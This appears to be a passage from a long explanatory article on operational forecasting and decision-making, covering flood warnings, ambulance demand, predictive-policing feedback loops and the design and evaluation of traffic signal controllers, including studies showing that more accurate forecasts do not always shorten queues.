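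A flood warning system can be judged by its recall, the share of floods that had a warning, and its precision, the share of warnings followed by a flood. Zlydenko and Cohen found that the US National Weather Service's flash flood warnings had a recall of 22% and a precision of 44%. They report that Google's model performs similarly in many of the countries where floods are most frequent.

Google made this comparison itself. It converted the American warnings to its own large squares and 24-hour windows, which may not suit warnings that forecasters wrote for smaller areas and shorter periods. It measured recall on floods in an international disaster database, which mostly contains severe events. It measured precision on floods reported in the news, so an alert for a real flood that no newspaper covered counted as a false alarm. When Google's staff checked 100 alerts per continent by hand,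 many apparent false alarms turned out to be real floods.

The same gap in news coverage affects training, because smaller floods in places with few reporters are more likely to be missing from the record derived from news reports. That record contains 85% to 100% of the severe floods in the international database from 2020 to 2026, according to Google Research's *Introducing Groundsource*. Google's recall figures also exclude countries with fewer than ten recorded events, including many in Africa, so the accuracy of the warnings is least certain there. A square of 400 square kilometres is larger than many cities, so a warning can justify putting crews on call but is too coarse to show which underpass to close.

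### Emergency calls and the problem of rare events

Ambulance services use forecasts to decide how many crews to schedule and where they should wait. According to *Ambulance Emergency Response Optimization in Developing Countries* (2018), early models related the number of calls in an area to measures such as household size, employment and literacy. Other models forecast calls by day, by block of hours or by hour. Newer methods forecast by both place and time, as *Predicting Ambulance Demand* (2015) did using records from Toronto's ambulance service.

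Emergency calls are rare in any one neighbourhood, which makes the usual score, mean absolute error (MAE), misleading. Suppose a neighbourhood averages half a call an hour and calls arrive at random. About 61% of hours then have no call, 30% have one and 9% have two or more. Forecasting zero for every hour gives an MAE of 0.5, while forecasting the true average of 0.5 gives an MAE of 0.61. A city that chose between these forecasts by MAE would therefore choose the one that always predicts zero calls.

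The pandemic changed the number and causes of emergency calls in 2020. *Predicting Covid-19 EMS Incidents from Daily Hospitalization Trends* (2021) forecast pandemic-related ambulance incidents from hospital figures, which provided information that earlier call records could not. Forecasts of New York's 311 requests became less accurate in 2020, but the effect on emergency calls may have been different, because people can put off a noise complaint but rarely delay a call about a heart attack.

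### When running short costs more than having too much

The cost of each kind of error determines which quantile to plan for. Suppose each unit of shortage costs S, each unit of surplus costs E, and p is the probability that demand stays at or below the planned amount. Adding one unit to the plan saves S with probability 1 − p and wastes E with probability p. The plan is best when the two balance:

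(1 − p) × S = p × E, so p = S / (S + E).

If a shortage costs nine times as much as a surplus, p = 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9, and the planner should use the 90% quantile. If the costs are equal, p is 0.5 and the median is best. These choices minimize the expected pinball loss from the section on prediction intervals, with p set by the costs.

In the neighbourhood that averages half a call an hour, 91% of hours have at most one call, so the 90% quantile is one ambulance. Ten such neighbourhoods planned separately would need ten ambulances. If any ambulance can reach all ten neighbourhoods, and each call occupies a crew for an hour, the service can instead plan for the total, which averages five calls an hour. Eight ambulances are then enough in 93% of hours. This saving depends on calls being independent between neighbourhoods. A heatwave raises calls everywhere at once, and eight ambulances would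 then be too few.

Grid operators treat forecast errors unequally. ERCOT's *Forecast Variability Report* (2026) grades the risk that load will be higher than forecast and the risk that wind and solar output will be lower, since these errors leave the grid short of power. An error above 3,000 MW in load, wind or solar counts as high. In the report for 10 September 2026, the risks at peak times were low for load and medium for wind and solar. The risk for net load, which is load minus wind and solar output, was high because moderate errors that each raise net load add up.

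PJM's January forecast was 5% too high, so some plants ran unnecessarily, at a time when gas was very expensive. A forecast 5% too low could have meant power cuts in freezing weather, so the error alone does not show that preparing for 147,000 MW was a bad decision.

Planning for the worst case also has drawbacks. *Long-Term Operational Planning Using Scenario-Based System Load Forecasting* (2026) describes how Dominion Energy, a utility in Virginia, used the highest load forecast for each month to decide when it could switch off power lines for maintenance. This made its assessments too cautious on days when the load would be much lower. The study replaced the monthly peak with scenarios at finer time steps so that Dominion could approve more maintenance.

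The formula requires a full distribution of possible demand, which many services do not have. *Probabilistic water demand forecasting using quantile regression algorithms* (2021) reports that most methods for forecasting urban water demand give only an average, and it tests methods that give quantiles instead. The quantiles must also be reliable under the conditions that matter. If a 90% quantile covers only 70% of outcomes during a heatwave, the city will run short about three times as often as planned.

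### Forecasts that change what they predict

Acting on a forecast can change the data that the next forecast uses, and sometimes makes the original forecast look wrong. On the afternoon of 25 January, PJM had customers in three zones reduce their use to relieve local power lines, so its meters recorded less load than the weather alone would have produced. A model trained on that reading would learn to expect too little demand in similar weather, unless the operator first adds the reduction back.

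In other cases, acting on a forecast makes it look right. Predictive policing software uses past crime records to forecast where crime will occur, and police departments use the forecasts to decide where to patrol. Patrols record the crimes they see, so the records grow fastest in the areas where the software forecast crime.

Suppose districts A and B have the same amount of crime, but by chance the records contain 55 incidents in A and 45 in B. Each day the city sends all ten of its patrols to the district with more records, and each patrol records one incident. After ten days the records show 155 incidents in A and still 45 in B. A's share of the records has risen from 55% to 78%, although crime has not changed. Checking whether patrols found crime where the software sent them would not reveal the problem, because they found it every day, but would have found as much in B.

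Dividing the patrols in proportion to the records is less extreme, but it does not correct the error. In the example, A would keep its 55% share indefinitely. If A really had 20% more crime than B, its true share of the crime would be 55%, but its share of the records would rise past that and keep rising. Starting from 50 records in each district, it would reach 61% after about 1,300 incidents and 72% after about 17,600.

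*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and Neville, 2017) uses a mathematical model to prove why feedback loops occur and reproduces them in simulations. How much harm a loop does depends on the difference in crime rates between areas. Kristian Lum and William Isaac studied PredPol, a widely used program. *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) reports that, in their study, the program marked predominantly Black neighbourhoods as hotspots, and the arrests that followed became new training data.

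Residents report many crimes themselves, wherever the patrols are, and this weakens the loop. If residents of each district in the first example also report ten incidents a day, A's share after ten days is 64% instead of 78%. In Ensign and colleagues' model, reports from residents also reduced the effect but did not remove it. A system that used only residents' reports would avoid this loop, provided that patrols did not change how often people report. It would work better for burglary, which victims usually report, than for drug offences, which police mostly discover themselves.

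Ensign and colleagues also showed that changing the inputs, without altering the prediction software, can stop the loop and let the system learn the true crime rate. The basic correction is to account for how heavily the police patrolled each district. If six patrols record 7.2 incidents a day in A and four record 4 in B, the rates per patrol are 1.2 and 1.0, which is the true ratio. This requires a record of where every patrol went and whether a patrol or a resident found each incident. It also requires some patrols in every district, because a district with none produces no patrol data to correct.

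## How traffic signals are controlled

A traffic forecast helps drivers only if someone or something acts on it, and at a junction that is usually the signal controller. Many controllers use no forecast. The simplest follow a timetable, and others react to detectors. Newer ones compare queues, plan ahead or apply a rule that software learned in a simulator. The more elaborate methods need more traffic data.

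### Fixed-time plans

A fixed-time controller measures nothing while it runs. An engineer works out the cycle and splits from past counts, usually with separate plans for different times of day and days of the week. The classic method, which F. V. Webster published in Britain in 1958, starts from each phase's flow ratio. This is the number of cars arriving in its busiest lane divided by the number that could leave if the light were always green. If Y is the sum of the ratios and L is the time per cycle lost to yellow and all-red, the cycle length that roughly minimises delay is

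C = (1.5 × L + 5) / (1 − Y).

At the crossroads from the opening example, twenty cars per lane reach the side street every 100 seconds and fifty could leave in that time, so its ratio is 0.4. If the main street's ratio is also 0.4 and the two phase changes lose 12 seconds, the cycle should last (18 + 5) / 0.2 = 115 seconds, with 51.5 seconds of green for each street.

If traffic then grows by a tenth, Y rises to 0.88 and the formula gives a cycle of 192 seconds, so drivers can wait a very long time at a red light. At Y = 1 the formula gives no answer, because no plan can serve that much traffic. The plan also goes out of date as travel patterns change, and the controller cannot detect this.

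### Actuated control

An actuated controller adjusts each green light with a few fixed rules. The green has a minimum length, and each car that crosses the detector extends it by a few seconds, up to a maximum. The controller skips a phase if no vehicle is waiting for it.

Suppose the minimum green is 10 seconds, the extension is 3 seconds, and cars cross the detector 8, 9, 11, 13 and 18 seconds into the green. The car at 13 seconds extends the green to 16 seconds. No other car arrives by then, so the light changes, and the fifth car waits for the next green.

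These rules do not compare queues, so cars arriving one at a time, less than 3 seconds apart, can hold the green until its maximum while twenty others wait at the red. Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, also point out that actuated control loses its flexibility when traffic is very light or very heavy. In light traffic, the minimum greens largely set the timing. When demand is well above capacity, most phases run to their maximum and the signal behaves like a fixed-time one.

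### SCOOT and SCATS

SCOOT, a British adaptive system that its developers described in print in 1982, adjusts cycles, splits and offsets, as Sydney's SCATS does. Its detectors are far upstream of the stop line, so it can predict when each group of cars will arrive. Shortly before a phase is due to change, it calculates whether a slightly earlier or later change would be better and, if so, shifts the timing by a few seconds. These small steps keep the signals coordinated but make the system slow to respond to a sudden surge in traffic.

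SCATS usually has its detectors at the stop line and estimates how much of each green the traffic used. Suppose ten cars cross during a 34-second green and the detector is empty for 24 seconds in total. In a dense queue it would be empty for about one second per car, or 10 seconds, so 14 seconds of green were wasted and the traffic used 20 of the 34 seconds, or 59%. If seventeen cars cross with 17 empty seconds, the figure is 100%. In the opening example, where a count of seventeen cars did not reveal a growing queue, this measure would show that the green was fully used, but not how long the queue was.

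*A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) lists the drawbacks of such centralised systems: their communication and computing needs grow with the network, a failure at the centre can disrupt coordination over a large area, and their predictions become less reliable the further ahead they reach.

### Max pressure

Max pressure needs no central computer or forecast. Each junction compares the queues on its own approaches with the queues on the roads its traffic is about to enter. It comes from a 1992 method for routing data through radio networks, which researchers adapted to traffic signals about twenty years later.

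For a movement from road l to road m, the weight is

w(l, m) = x(l, m) − Σₚ r(m, p) × x(m, p).

Here x(l, m) is the number of cars waiting to make the movement, x(m, p) is the number on road m waiting to continue to road p, and r(m, p) is the share of drivers who go that way. The pressure of a phase adds up the weights of its movements, each multiplied by c(l, m), the rate at which cars can leave:

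P(phase) = Σ w(l, m) × c(l, m).

The phase with the highest pressure gets the green until the next decision.

Suppose 12 cars are waiting north-south with 9 downstream, and 8 are waiting east-west with 1 downstream. If cars leave both approaches at the same rate, east-west gets the green light because the difference between its waiting and downstream cars is larger (8 − 1 = 7, against 12 − 9 = 3). Its queue is shorter, but the north-south cars would only join another queue.

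The 9 downstream is a weighted average. For example, if 60% of drivers go straight at the next junction and 40% turn, then 13 cars waiting there to go straight and 3 waiting to turn would give 0.6 × 13 + 0.4 × 3 = 9. Pressure also depends on the departure rate. If the north-south road had three lanes and the east-west road one, the pressures would be 9 and 7, and north-south would get the green light.

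The basic rule ignores the seconds lost when the lights change. A common correction reduces the departure rate of any phase that does not already have the green. With a decision every 15 seconds and 5 seconds lost per change, east-west's pressure falls from 7 to 7 × 10/15 = 4.7, which is still higher than north-south's 3. If east-west's pressure had been 4, it would have fallen to 2.7 and north-south would have kept the green.

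### What the stability theorem assumes

Max pressure is popular with researchers because it provably keeps the average total queue below a fixed limit for any feasible demand, without any information about the demand itself. Demand is feasible if some mix of phases, each used for a fixed share of the time, gives every movement more capacity than its average traffic needs. Pravin Varaiya proved the queue result for a network of signals in 2013, and *Distributed Traffic Signal Control for Maximum Network Throughput* (2012) proved a similar one.

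The proof tracks the sum of the squared queue lengths. Let |X| be the square root of that sum. For feasible demand, the expected change in |X|² over one step is at most k − ε × |X|, where k and ε are positive constants. If k is 600 and ε is 3, the sum is expected to shrink whenever |X| is above 200, and the long-run average of |X| cannot exceed 200. The theorem guarantees that the queues will not grow forever, but they may still be long.

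It rests on several assumptions, most of which real streets break:

- Cars that leave one junction join the next queue immediately, with no driving time.
- Roads have unlimited room, so a queue never blocks the junction behind it.
- Every turning movement has its own queue, with no shared lanes.
- The share of drivers turning each way is known and does not change.
- Arrivals vary at random around a constant average, independently from one period to the next.
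- Changing phase takes no time.

The rule can also leave a single car on a quiet side street waiting for a long time, because one car creates little pressure. Some versions therefore run the phases in a fixed order with a minimum green time for each. Al Asif and colleagues report that these versions are closer to normal practice but generally less efficient, and that the stability guarantee of one such version holds for a smaller range of demand.

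Al Asif and colleagues simulated six versions of max pressure on a grid of 64 junctions, with intervals of 6 to 24 seconds between decisions. The interval had a large effect on delay for all six versions, and the best interval differed between them. The paper also describes an experiment on a 33-junction network in which installing max pressure at every junction cut total travel time by 8.2%, while installing it at only eight well-chosen junctions cut it by 10.4%. A city may therefore reduce travel time more by converting selected junctions than by converting all of them.

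### Planning ahead with model predictive control

Model predictive control uses a forecast directly. The controller predicts arrivals over a short period, compares possible sequences of phases, carries out the first step of the best one, and then repeats the calculation with new readings.

Suppose north-south has the green but its road is empty, and three cars are waiting east-west. Upstream detectors show ten north-south cars approaching. Cars cross two seconds apart, each phase change takes six seconds, and a six-second green is allowed. The table gives the total waiting time of all cars from now on, in seconds.

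| Ten cars arrive in | Change to east-west now | Keep north-south green until they pass |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | **30** | 144 |
| 8 seconds | 150 | **108** |

If the group is 20 seconds away, the three cars can cross and the lights can change back before it arrives. If it is only 8 seconds away, changing the lights would make each of its ten cars wait 12 seconds. A max-pressure rule that counts only queued cars would give east-west traffic the green light in both cases.

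Baluja, Covell and Sukthankar (2017), in *Traffic Lights with Auction-Based Controllers*, built a planner of this kind, inspired by a system in Pittsburgh. It uses detectors on every lane within 15 seconds' drive of the junction, spaced about three seconds' drive apart. Whenever a car is due to arrive, the software adds new possible schedules to its list. If two schedules end on the same phase with the same number of waiting cars, it drops the one with the higher total penalty. The total includes penalties for stopping a car, for each second of waiting and for each change of phase.

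The planner needs many detectors, and errors in its predicted arrival times make its schedule worse. In simulations based on phone data from Mountain View and Chicago, it did worse than Baluja and colleagues' simpler controller, in which each phase bids for the green with a weighted sum of local detector readings. They wrote and tuned both controllers, so this is not strong evidence against planning in general.

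### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, nobody writes the timing rule. Software tries out signal changes in a simulator, receives a numerical score after each one, and gradually shifts towards choices that lead to higher scores. Kwesiga and colleagues define the three main parts for a single junction as follows:

- The state is what the controller observes: the number of vehicles in each lane and how long each current green has lasted.
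- The action is the next pair of phases to run, chosen from eight pairs that do not conflict.
- The reward is minus the sum of all vehicles' delays, each divided by 300 seconds. If ten cars have each lost 30 seconds, the reward is −1.

Q-learning is a standard way to learn from these scores. It estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. After each action it updates the estimate:

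Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state. The discount γ sets how much future rewards count, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the estimate for giving east-west the green is −20, the reward is −6, and the best estimate in the new state is −10. With γ = 0.9, the result has a value of −6 + 0.9 × (−10) = −15, which is better than the estimate. With α = 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way to −15, becoming −19.5.

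Eight lanes with 0 to 20 cars each have about 38 billion possible states, too many for a table of estimates to be practical, so a neural network estimates the values instead. Kwesiga and colleagues use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate the value of each state, and limits how much each update can change the choices. Their controller's scores levelled off after about 500 simulated hours. Training takes place in simulators because that much training on a real street would mean about three weeks of trial and error with live traffic.

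PressLight, published in 2019, builds its reward from pressure. It divides the cars on each road by the number that fit there, takes the difference between upstream and downstream for every movement, and adds up the results:

r = −|Σ (x(l) / xmax(l) − x(m) / xmax(m))|.

In the max-pressure example, if every road has room for 40 cars, the differences are 3/40 and 7/40 and the reward is −0.25. Letting seven cars through from either approach changes the reward to −0.10, so the immediate reward does not favour east-west. The controller can learn to prefer east-west only from later steps, when cars sent north-south get stuck behind the nine already there.

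The stability theorem for max-pressure control does not cover a network trained with a pressure reward, because the network can choose a phase that does not have the highest pressure. Zhu and Tan (2026) preserve the guarantee in *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* by keeping the max-pressure structure and using learning only to adjust how several kinds of pressure are combined.

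### Many signals learning at once

Training several signals together is harder than training one. Suppose signal A learns that a long eastbound green works well because the next signal, B, clears the cars that A sends. If B then changes its rule, the same action at A with the same queue leads to a different result. This is a concept shift for A, and A's changes cause the same problem for B.

One controller for the whole network avoids this, but it has to choose among all combinations of phases. Twelve junctions with four phases each have 4¹², or almost 17 million, combinations. *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (Song, Eder and colleagues, 2026) compared three arrangements on a simulated road with three junctions. A central controller gave the lowest travel times, and independent controllers, which observed only their own junctions, gave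 slightly longer ones. A single policy shared by all three junctions did relatively worse as traffic along the main road increased, because the middle junction has a different role from the two at the ends.

The shared policy can run on a network of a different size without retraining. Song and colleagues copied it to a road with 13 junctions 700 metres apart, where 57% of cars on the main road drove the whole way without stopping. About 93% got through a single junction without stopping, so about 39% would pass all 13 if the chance of stopping at each were independent. The signals therefore coordinated to some extent without exchanging data, though the main road carried traffic in only one direction.

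### Controllers that use language models

A language model can choose phases directly. *EvoSignal* (2026) describes how LLMLight does this by turning the traffic readings into a text prompt, from which a model such as GPT-4 selects the next phase. LightGPT is a smaller model trained for this task. These controllers can give reasons in plain language, but those reasons may not be what determined the choice. Every decision at every junction also takes computing time.

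EvoSignal uses language models only to design the control program. The models start from 11 hand-checked programs and revise the code over 200 rounds, and a simulator scores each version. The finished program is ordinary code that an engineer can read and edit. One version gives a phase higher priority the longer it has gone unserved and the more cars are waiting, and lower priority when the road ahead is busy.

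*Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026), a review, found that the evidence supports using language models to query data, interpret incidents, suggest strategies and explain decisions. It found no evidence that language models control signals better than specialised methods.

### Limits that simulators often leave out

A real controller has to respect limits that many simulated ones do not face:

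- Minimum green. A phase cannot end after a few seconds just because another queue has grown.
- Clearance, meaning the yellow and all-red between phases. Baluja and colleagues set the yellow to the time a driver needs to react and brake to a stop, which is 5.6 seconds at 50 kilometres per hour.
- Pedestrian crossing time. At a walking speed of 1.07 metres per second, a 24-metre road takes 22 seconds to cross. With 7 seconds to start walking, the side street needs about 29 seconds of green.
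- Fixed phase order. Drivers expect a regular sequence, and many signal programs forbid certain changes. On networks built from real American signal plans, Al Rafi and colleagues found that one common type of rule blocks about 43% of the changes a simulator would allow.

Shielding software blocks forbidden actions before they reach the lights, but a controller trained without those limits may choose badly among the remaining actions. Kwesiga and colleagues trained their controller with minimum green times, clearance times and the permitted phase order. The tests in *EvoSignal* let the controller choose any of four phases every 30 seconds, and Song and colleagues simulated only two phases with no turning traffic. All three studies measured vehicles but not pedestrians.

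### Whose delay counts

The reward in reinforcement learning, like the weights in max pressure, determines which drivers the signals save time for. Kwesiga and colleagues' reward adds up the delay of all vehicles, so a movement with few cars has little influence. In one test, two left turns with only 60 cars an hour each had slightly longer waits than under actuated control, although most other movements improved.

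Counting people instead of vehicles can change which direction gets the green light. One version of max pressure in Al Asif and colleagues' review multiplies each weight by the average number of people per waiting vehicle. In the example above, suppose one of the 12 north-south vehicles is a bus with 40 people and every other vehicle carries one person. The north-south average is 51/12 = 4.25, so its weight rises from 3 to 12.75, above east-west's 7. Another version gives trucks and buses extra weight to reduce emissions, which oddly gives better service to vehicles that pollute more.

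A signal controller takes pedestrians into account only if the city chooses to include them. Al Asif and colleagues describe a controller that gives pedestrians a green light once they have waited for a set time. In simulation, a shorter limit cut pedestrians' delay substantially but increased drivers' delay and let fewer vehicles through. No calculation can determine the right limit, so a city should set it openly, like any other transport policy, rather than leave it to the software supplier.

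Even among measures of vehicle traffic, the choice of which to optimize affects the results. EvoSignal's search was run twice with different weights on these measures. On one network, the program designed mainly for travel time and queue length had an average trip of 272 seconds and an average stop of 42 seconds. The program with more weight on waiting time had a longer average trip (278 seconds) but a shorter average stop (34 seconds).

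### What simulated comparisons have found

Controllers usually look best when compared with a poor alternative, so the most useful comparisons are with a well-tuned actuated signal. Kwesiga and colleagues made this comparison for a hypothetical junction, optimising the actuated timings for the same traffic pattern that the learned controller had trained on. The learned controller reduced average delay by 11% to 32%, depending on the traffic movement.

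The result is promising, but it comes from a simulation with default driver behaviour and no right turns. Total demand ranged from half to just over the junction's capacity, the range in which adaptive control can make the most difference. The learned controller also received a count of all vehicles in every lane, which an actuated signal does not use, so some of the gain may come from better data rather than learning.

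Results also depend on what a study calls actuated. Alsaqabi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, simulated a junction in Kuwait with real hourly traffic counts. The learned controller cut delay by 46% compared with fixed-time control and by 34% compared with "actuated" control. The "actuated" controller sets the length of each green from the queue and does not extend it car by car, so the 34% does not measure the gain over an ordinary actuated signal.

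*EvoSignal* compares more methods but includes no actuated controller. It simulated networks of 12 junctions in Jinan and 16 in Hangzhou, with an hour of traffic based on real demand. The table gives average travel time and the average length of a stop, in seconds, for one scenario in each city. The figures for the other controllers come from earlier publications.

| Controller | Jinan, travel time | Jinan, stop | Hangzhou, travel time | Hangzhou, stop |
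|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | 482 | 71 | 487 | 73 |
| Max pressure | 282 | 45 | 348 | 71 |
| PressLight | 292 | 51 | 417 | 150 |
| Advanced-CoLight (learned) | 275 | 49 | 329 | 77 |
| LLMLight with GPT-4 | 275 | 47 | 336 | 66 |
| LightGPT | **274** | 43 | 331 | 64 |
| EvoSignal program | 278 | **34** | **328** | **31** |

Moving from fixed-time control to max pressure cut travel time by 42% in Jinan and 29% in Hangzhou. No other controller in the table improved on max pressure by more than 3% in Jinan or 6% in Hangzhou. PressLight was 3% to 20% slower than max pressure in all five scenarios, although its reward includes pressure. Stops were shorter under the EvoSignal program partly because its objective included waiting time. A city with fixed-time signals could get most of the benefit seen in these simulations from a simple rule that responds to queues.

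Average travel time is a poor measure of how much traffic a controller can handle. Song and colleagues therefore measured capacity regions, the combinations of main-road and side-road demand for which queues stay stable. They trained their three learned controllers at a single level of demand, 700 vehicles an hour in each direction, which is close to the limit for max pressure. All three stayed stable over a considerably larger set of combinations than max pressure. Max pressure did especially badly as traffic on the main road grew, since those cars pass three signals.

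This does not contradict the stability theorem, because the simulated road does not meet the theorem's assumptions. Cars need time to drive between junctions, and each change of phase includes two seconds of amber. The advantage might also be smaller if max pressure used a better decision interval. All the controllers made a decision every 17 seconds, and Al Asif and colleagues found in tests that max pressure is sensitive to this interval.

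## When a better forecast does not improve the signals

A controller that plans ahead needs a forecast of arrivals, but a more accurate forecast often doesn't shorten the queues. A signal has only a few possible actions, and a forecast affects traffic only if it changes which one the controller takes. *PolyStepOR* (2026), which presents a way to train forecasts for use in decisions, points out that a large error may leave a decision unchanged, while a small error near the point where the choice flips can lead to a much worse decision.

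### A larger error and a better green

The crossroads from the opening example has a 100-second cycle that loses 12 seconds to yellow and all-red. The software chooses between two plans, picking the one that should leave fewer cars waiting at the end of the cycle. The main-street plan gives the main street 54 seconds of green and the side street 34, enough for 27 and 17 cars per lane. The side-street plan gives them 48 and 40 seconds, enough for 24 and 20 cars per lane.

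| | Main street | Side street | MAE | Left waiting, main-street plan | Left waiting, side-street plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars that arrive | 23 | 20 | | 3 | **0** |
| Forecast A | 25 | 17 | 2.5 | **0** | 1 |
| Forecast B | 16 | 28 | 7.5 | 11 | **8** |

Forecast A's average error is a third of forecast B's, but it leads to the main-street plan, which leaves three cars per lane waiting on the side street. Forecast B has errors of seven and eight cars, yet it leads to the plan that clears both streets.

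If the side-street forecast is correct at 20 cars, any main-street forecast from 0 to 26 leads to the same choice. But if the side-street forecast is 17, three cars too low, there is no reason to lengthen that street's green.

Small forecast errors also matter when the road beyond a junction is about to fill up. Suppose that road has room for 20 cars and holds 10, and the next green would add 8. If one more car turns in from a side street, all 19 fit, but if four do, two cars stop inside the junction and block the cross traffic. On a road with room for 60 cars, a forecast that missed three of those four cars would make no difference.

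### Nine junctions in Xuancheng

In *When Better Traffic Forecasts Fail to Improve Signal Control*, Long, Lei and colleagues (2026) traced the effect of a traffic forecast through to the queues at signals. They reconstructed demand from traffic records for 29 days of April 2023 in the Chinese city of Xuancheng, filling gaps in recorded routes with shortest paths. They then used this demand to simulate nine junctions with signals. They trained on 13 days, tuned and calibrated on nine, and tested on the last seven.

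The forecasts covered each of the next 15 minutes. On the roads entering the network, a model built from decision trees had an MAE of 1.90 cars, 4.03% lower than the historical average's 1.98. For forecasts split by turning movement, the reduction was 3.92%, and 8.20% when demand was high. Conformally calibrated 90% intervals covered 90.72% of outcomes overall but only 75.66% at high demand. Part of that shortfall is unavoidable because the researchers grouped the cases by their outcome, as with the traffic transitions discussed earlier.

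In the control simulation, the planner could make a new decision every 30 seconds, and results were measured from 7:00 to 8:00. The planner calculated the next 60 seconds of traffic for every available combination of phases and chose the one with the lowest total of queues plus a penalty for roads more than 80% full. Long and colleagues ran it with no information about future arrivals, with the forecasts, and with the exact future departures of every car. Queues are measured in vehicle-seconds, so ten cars waiting for a minute count as 600.

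| Controller | Queues | Cars leaving the network | Share of road-time at least 80% full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | 1,069,814 | 2,968 | 13.63% |
| Max pressure | 851,685 | 3,073 | **9.59%** |
| Planner, no future arrivals | **851,022** | **3,103** | 10.37% |
| Planner, forecasts | 902,821 | 3,028 | 10.33% |
| Planner, perfect information | 879,866 | 3,090 | 9.97% |

Queues were 6.09% longer with forecasts and 3.39% longer with perfect information than under the planner that had no information about future arrivals. The 95% intervals, from resampling the seven days, run from a 1.2% fall to a 12.9% rise for forecasts and from a 3.1% fall to a 7.2% rise for perfect information. Both intervals include no change, so the results do not show a dependable benefit or harm from forecasts. Replacing fixed-time control with max pressure, which uses no forecast, cut queues by 20%.

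The experiment compares planning with a forecast to planning without one. Long and colleagues did not run the planner on the historical average, so the table cannot show what effect the 4% gain in accuracy had by itself.

### Four checks between the forecast and the signal

Long and colleagues found several faults while producing these results, and they propose checks that a city could run in the same order before blaming or crediting a forecast.

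An early version of the controller made decisions partway through each minute using a forecast that relied on the complete count for that minute. At 7:10:30, for example, it used a count that would not exist until 7:11. Using information that is not yet available at the time of a decision is called leakage. The corrected version takes the forecast from the end of the previous minute, subtracts the cars that have already arrived, and spreads the rest over the remaining seconds. If the forecast was six cars and four have arrived by 7:10:30, two remain for the next half-minute.

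Leakage is easy to introduce when a researcher rebuilds the past from an archive. *The Hidden Look-Ahead* (Alfalah, 2026) compared the publication times of 128,656 British wind, solar and electricity demand forecasts with the closing times of two power auctions. The archive labels each forecast with the time its weather model started, but the forecast is published hours later. At one of the two auctions, for six of ten weather-model set-ups, the latest forecast labelled before the auction closed had not yet been published on more than 99% of days.

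With the American GFS weather model, the error of using a forecast before its publication occurred at the morning auction on 0.6% of winter days and 99.8% of summer days. The 6:00 UTC run typically appears at about 9:36 UTC, and the auction closes at 9:50 British time, which is 9:50 UTC in winter and 8:50 UTC in summer. The premature forecasts looked between 9% worse and 24% better than those actually available at the time, depending on the case. Alfalah recommends checking publication timestamps before fitting any model. A model trained on leaked data receives older inputs in live use than it did in training.

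A forecast of the total traffic arriving on a road may not help a controller choose a signal phase, because it doesn't show how many cars will go straight and how many will turn, and these may need different phases. When Long and colleagues gave their controller forecasts of totals, tuning set the forecast horizon to zero minutes, which switched the forecast off. They then split each total using the turning shares of the past hour and added the result to a pressure-based controller, but tuning gave these forecasts no weight either. Even with exact future counts for each movement, queues were 0.22% longer than under max pressure.

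The simulated network also offered few signal options. Seven of its nine junctions had only one distinct set of movements to serve, so no forecast could change their signals. The other two had eight options each, for a total of 64 combinations.

If a controller does no better when it knows the future exactly, there is no credible reason to expect a more accurate forecast to help it. On two days set aside for tuning, perfect information made this controller's queues 1.38% longer. Long and colleagues' own rule was to stop there, but they ran the seven test days once, without further tuning, to measure the negative result.

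In theory, extra information cannot hurt an ideal decision-maker, who could always ignore it. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) derives from the definition of the best policy that the value of prediction is never negative. A loss with perfect information therefore points to a problem with the controller, or to a mismatch between what it optimises and what the test measures. Both may have occurred in Xuancheng. Where two movements compete for the same green, the planner's model splits it between them in proportion, but the simulator serves cars in order of arrival. The planner also penalises nearly full roads, and perfect information reduced the time roads spent nearly full by 3.78%, though the interval again includes zero.

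A test by Long and colleagues shows that the planner can use a forecast. They built an artificial junction with two similar queues and a burst of cars about to join one of them. The planner served the other queue when it had no information about future arrivals, but switched when it did, and its calculated cost fell by 61.5%, from 3,195.8 to 1,230.0. This reduction is in the planner's own cost calculation, for a case designed to make future arrivals matter, so it doesn't indicate how much a real junction could gain.

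The Xuancheng result comes from only one month in one city, with seven test days and a simplified queue model that leaves out lane changes and individual driving behaviour. The "perfect" information was the time each car set off, not when it reached the network. The planner also assumed that one phase would run for the whole 60 seconds. Because only two junctions had a real choice, the study provides little evidence about networks where most signals have several useful options.

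### Simulations in which prediction did help

One such network is a model of Ingolstadt, Germany, in which all 21 junctions have a choice of phases. Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) simulated crashes and breakdowns on it in *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*. Their planner uses a neural network that predicts how queues will respond to each possible phase, whereas the Xuancheng forecasts covered only arrivals. When they replaced the neural network with standard queue formulas and kept the measurements, planner and objective the same, average travel time rose by 31% with one set of formulas and 34% with a more detailed set. On a regular grid of identical streets, the same replacement added only 3.3 seconds per trip.

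Forecast error alone would not have shown so large a difference. For forecasts one minute ahead, the neural network's mean absolute error was 0.170 cars per lane, compared with 0.206 and 0.202 for the formulas and 0.199 for repeating the last reading. The simpler formulas were more accurate than the neural network for cars queueing further back, before the road widens into separate lanes. But in more than half of 150 test situations, they gave the same forecast for these cars whichever signal phase the planner considered, so that forecast could not help it choose a phase.

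Nguyen and colleagues therefore also tested whether each model picked the right phase. They replayed the 150 situations, simulated every permitted phase at one junction for a minute, and compared the outcomes with the models' choices. At junctions with mostly short lanes, the neural network picked the best phase in 74% of cases and the formulas in 60%. Over all 150 situations, the difference was too small to rule out chance. A city could run this test on its own simulator before paying for a more accurate forecast.

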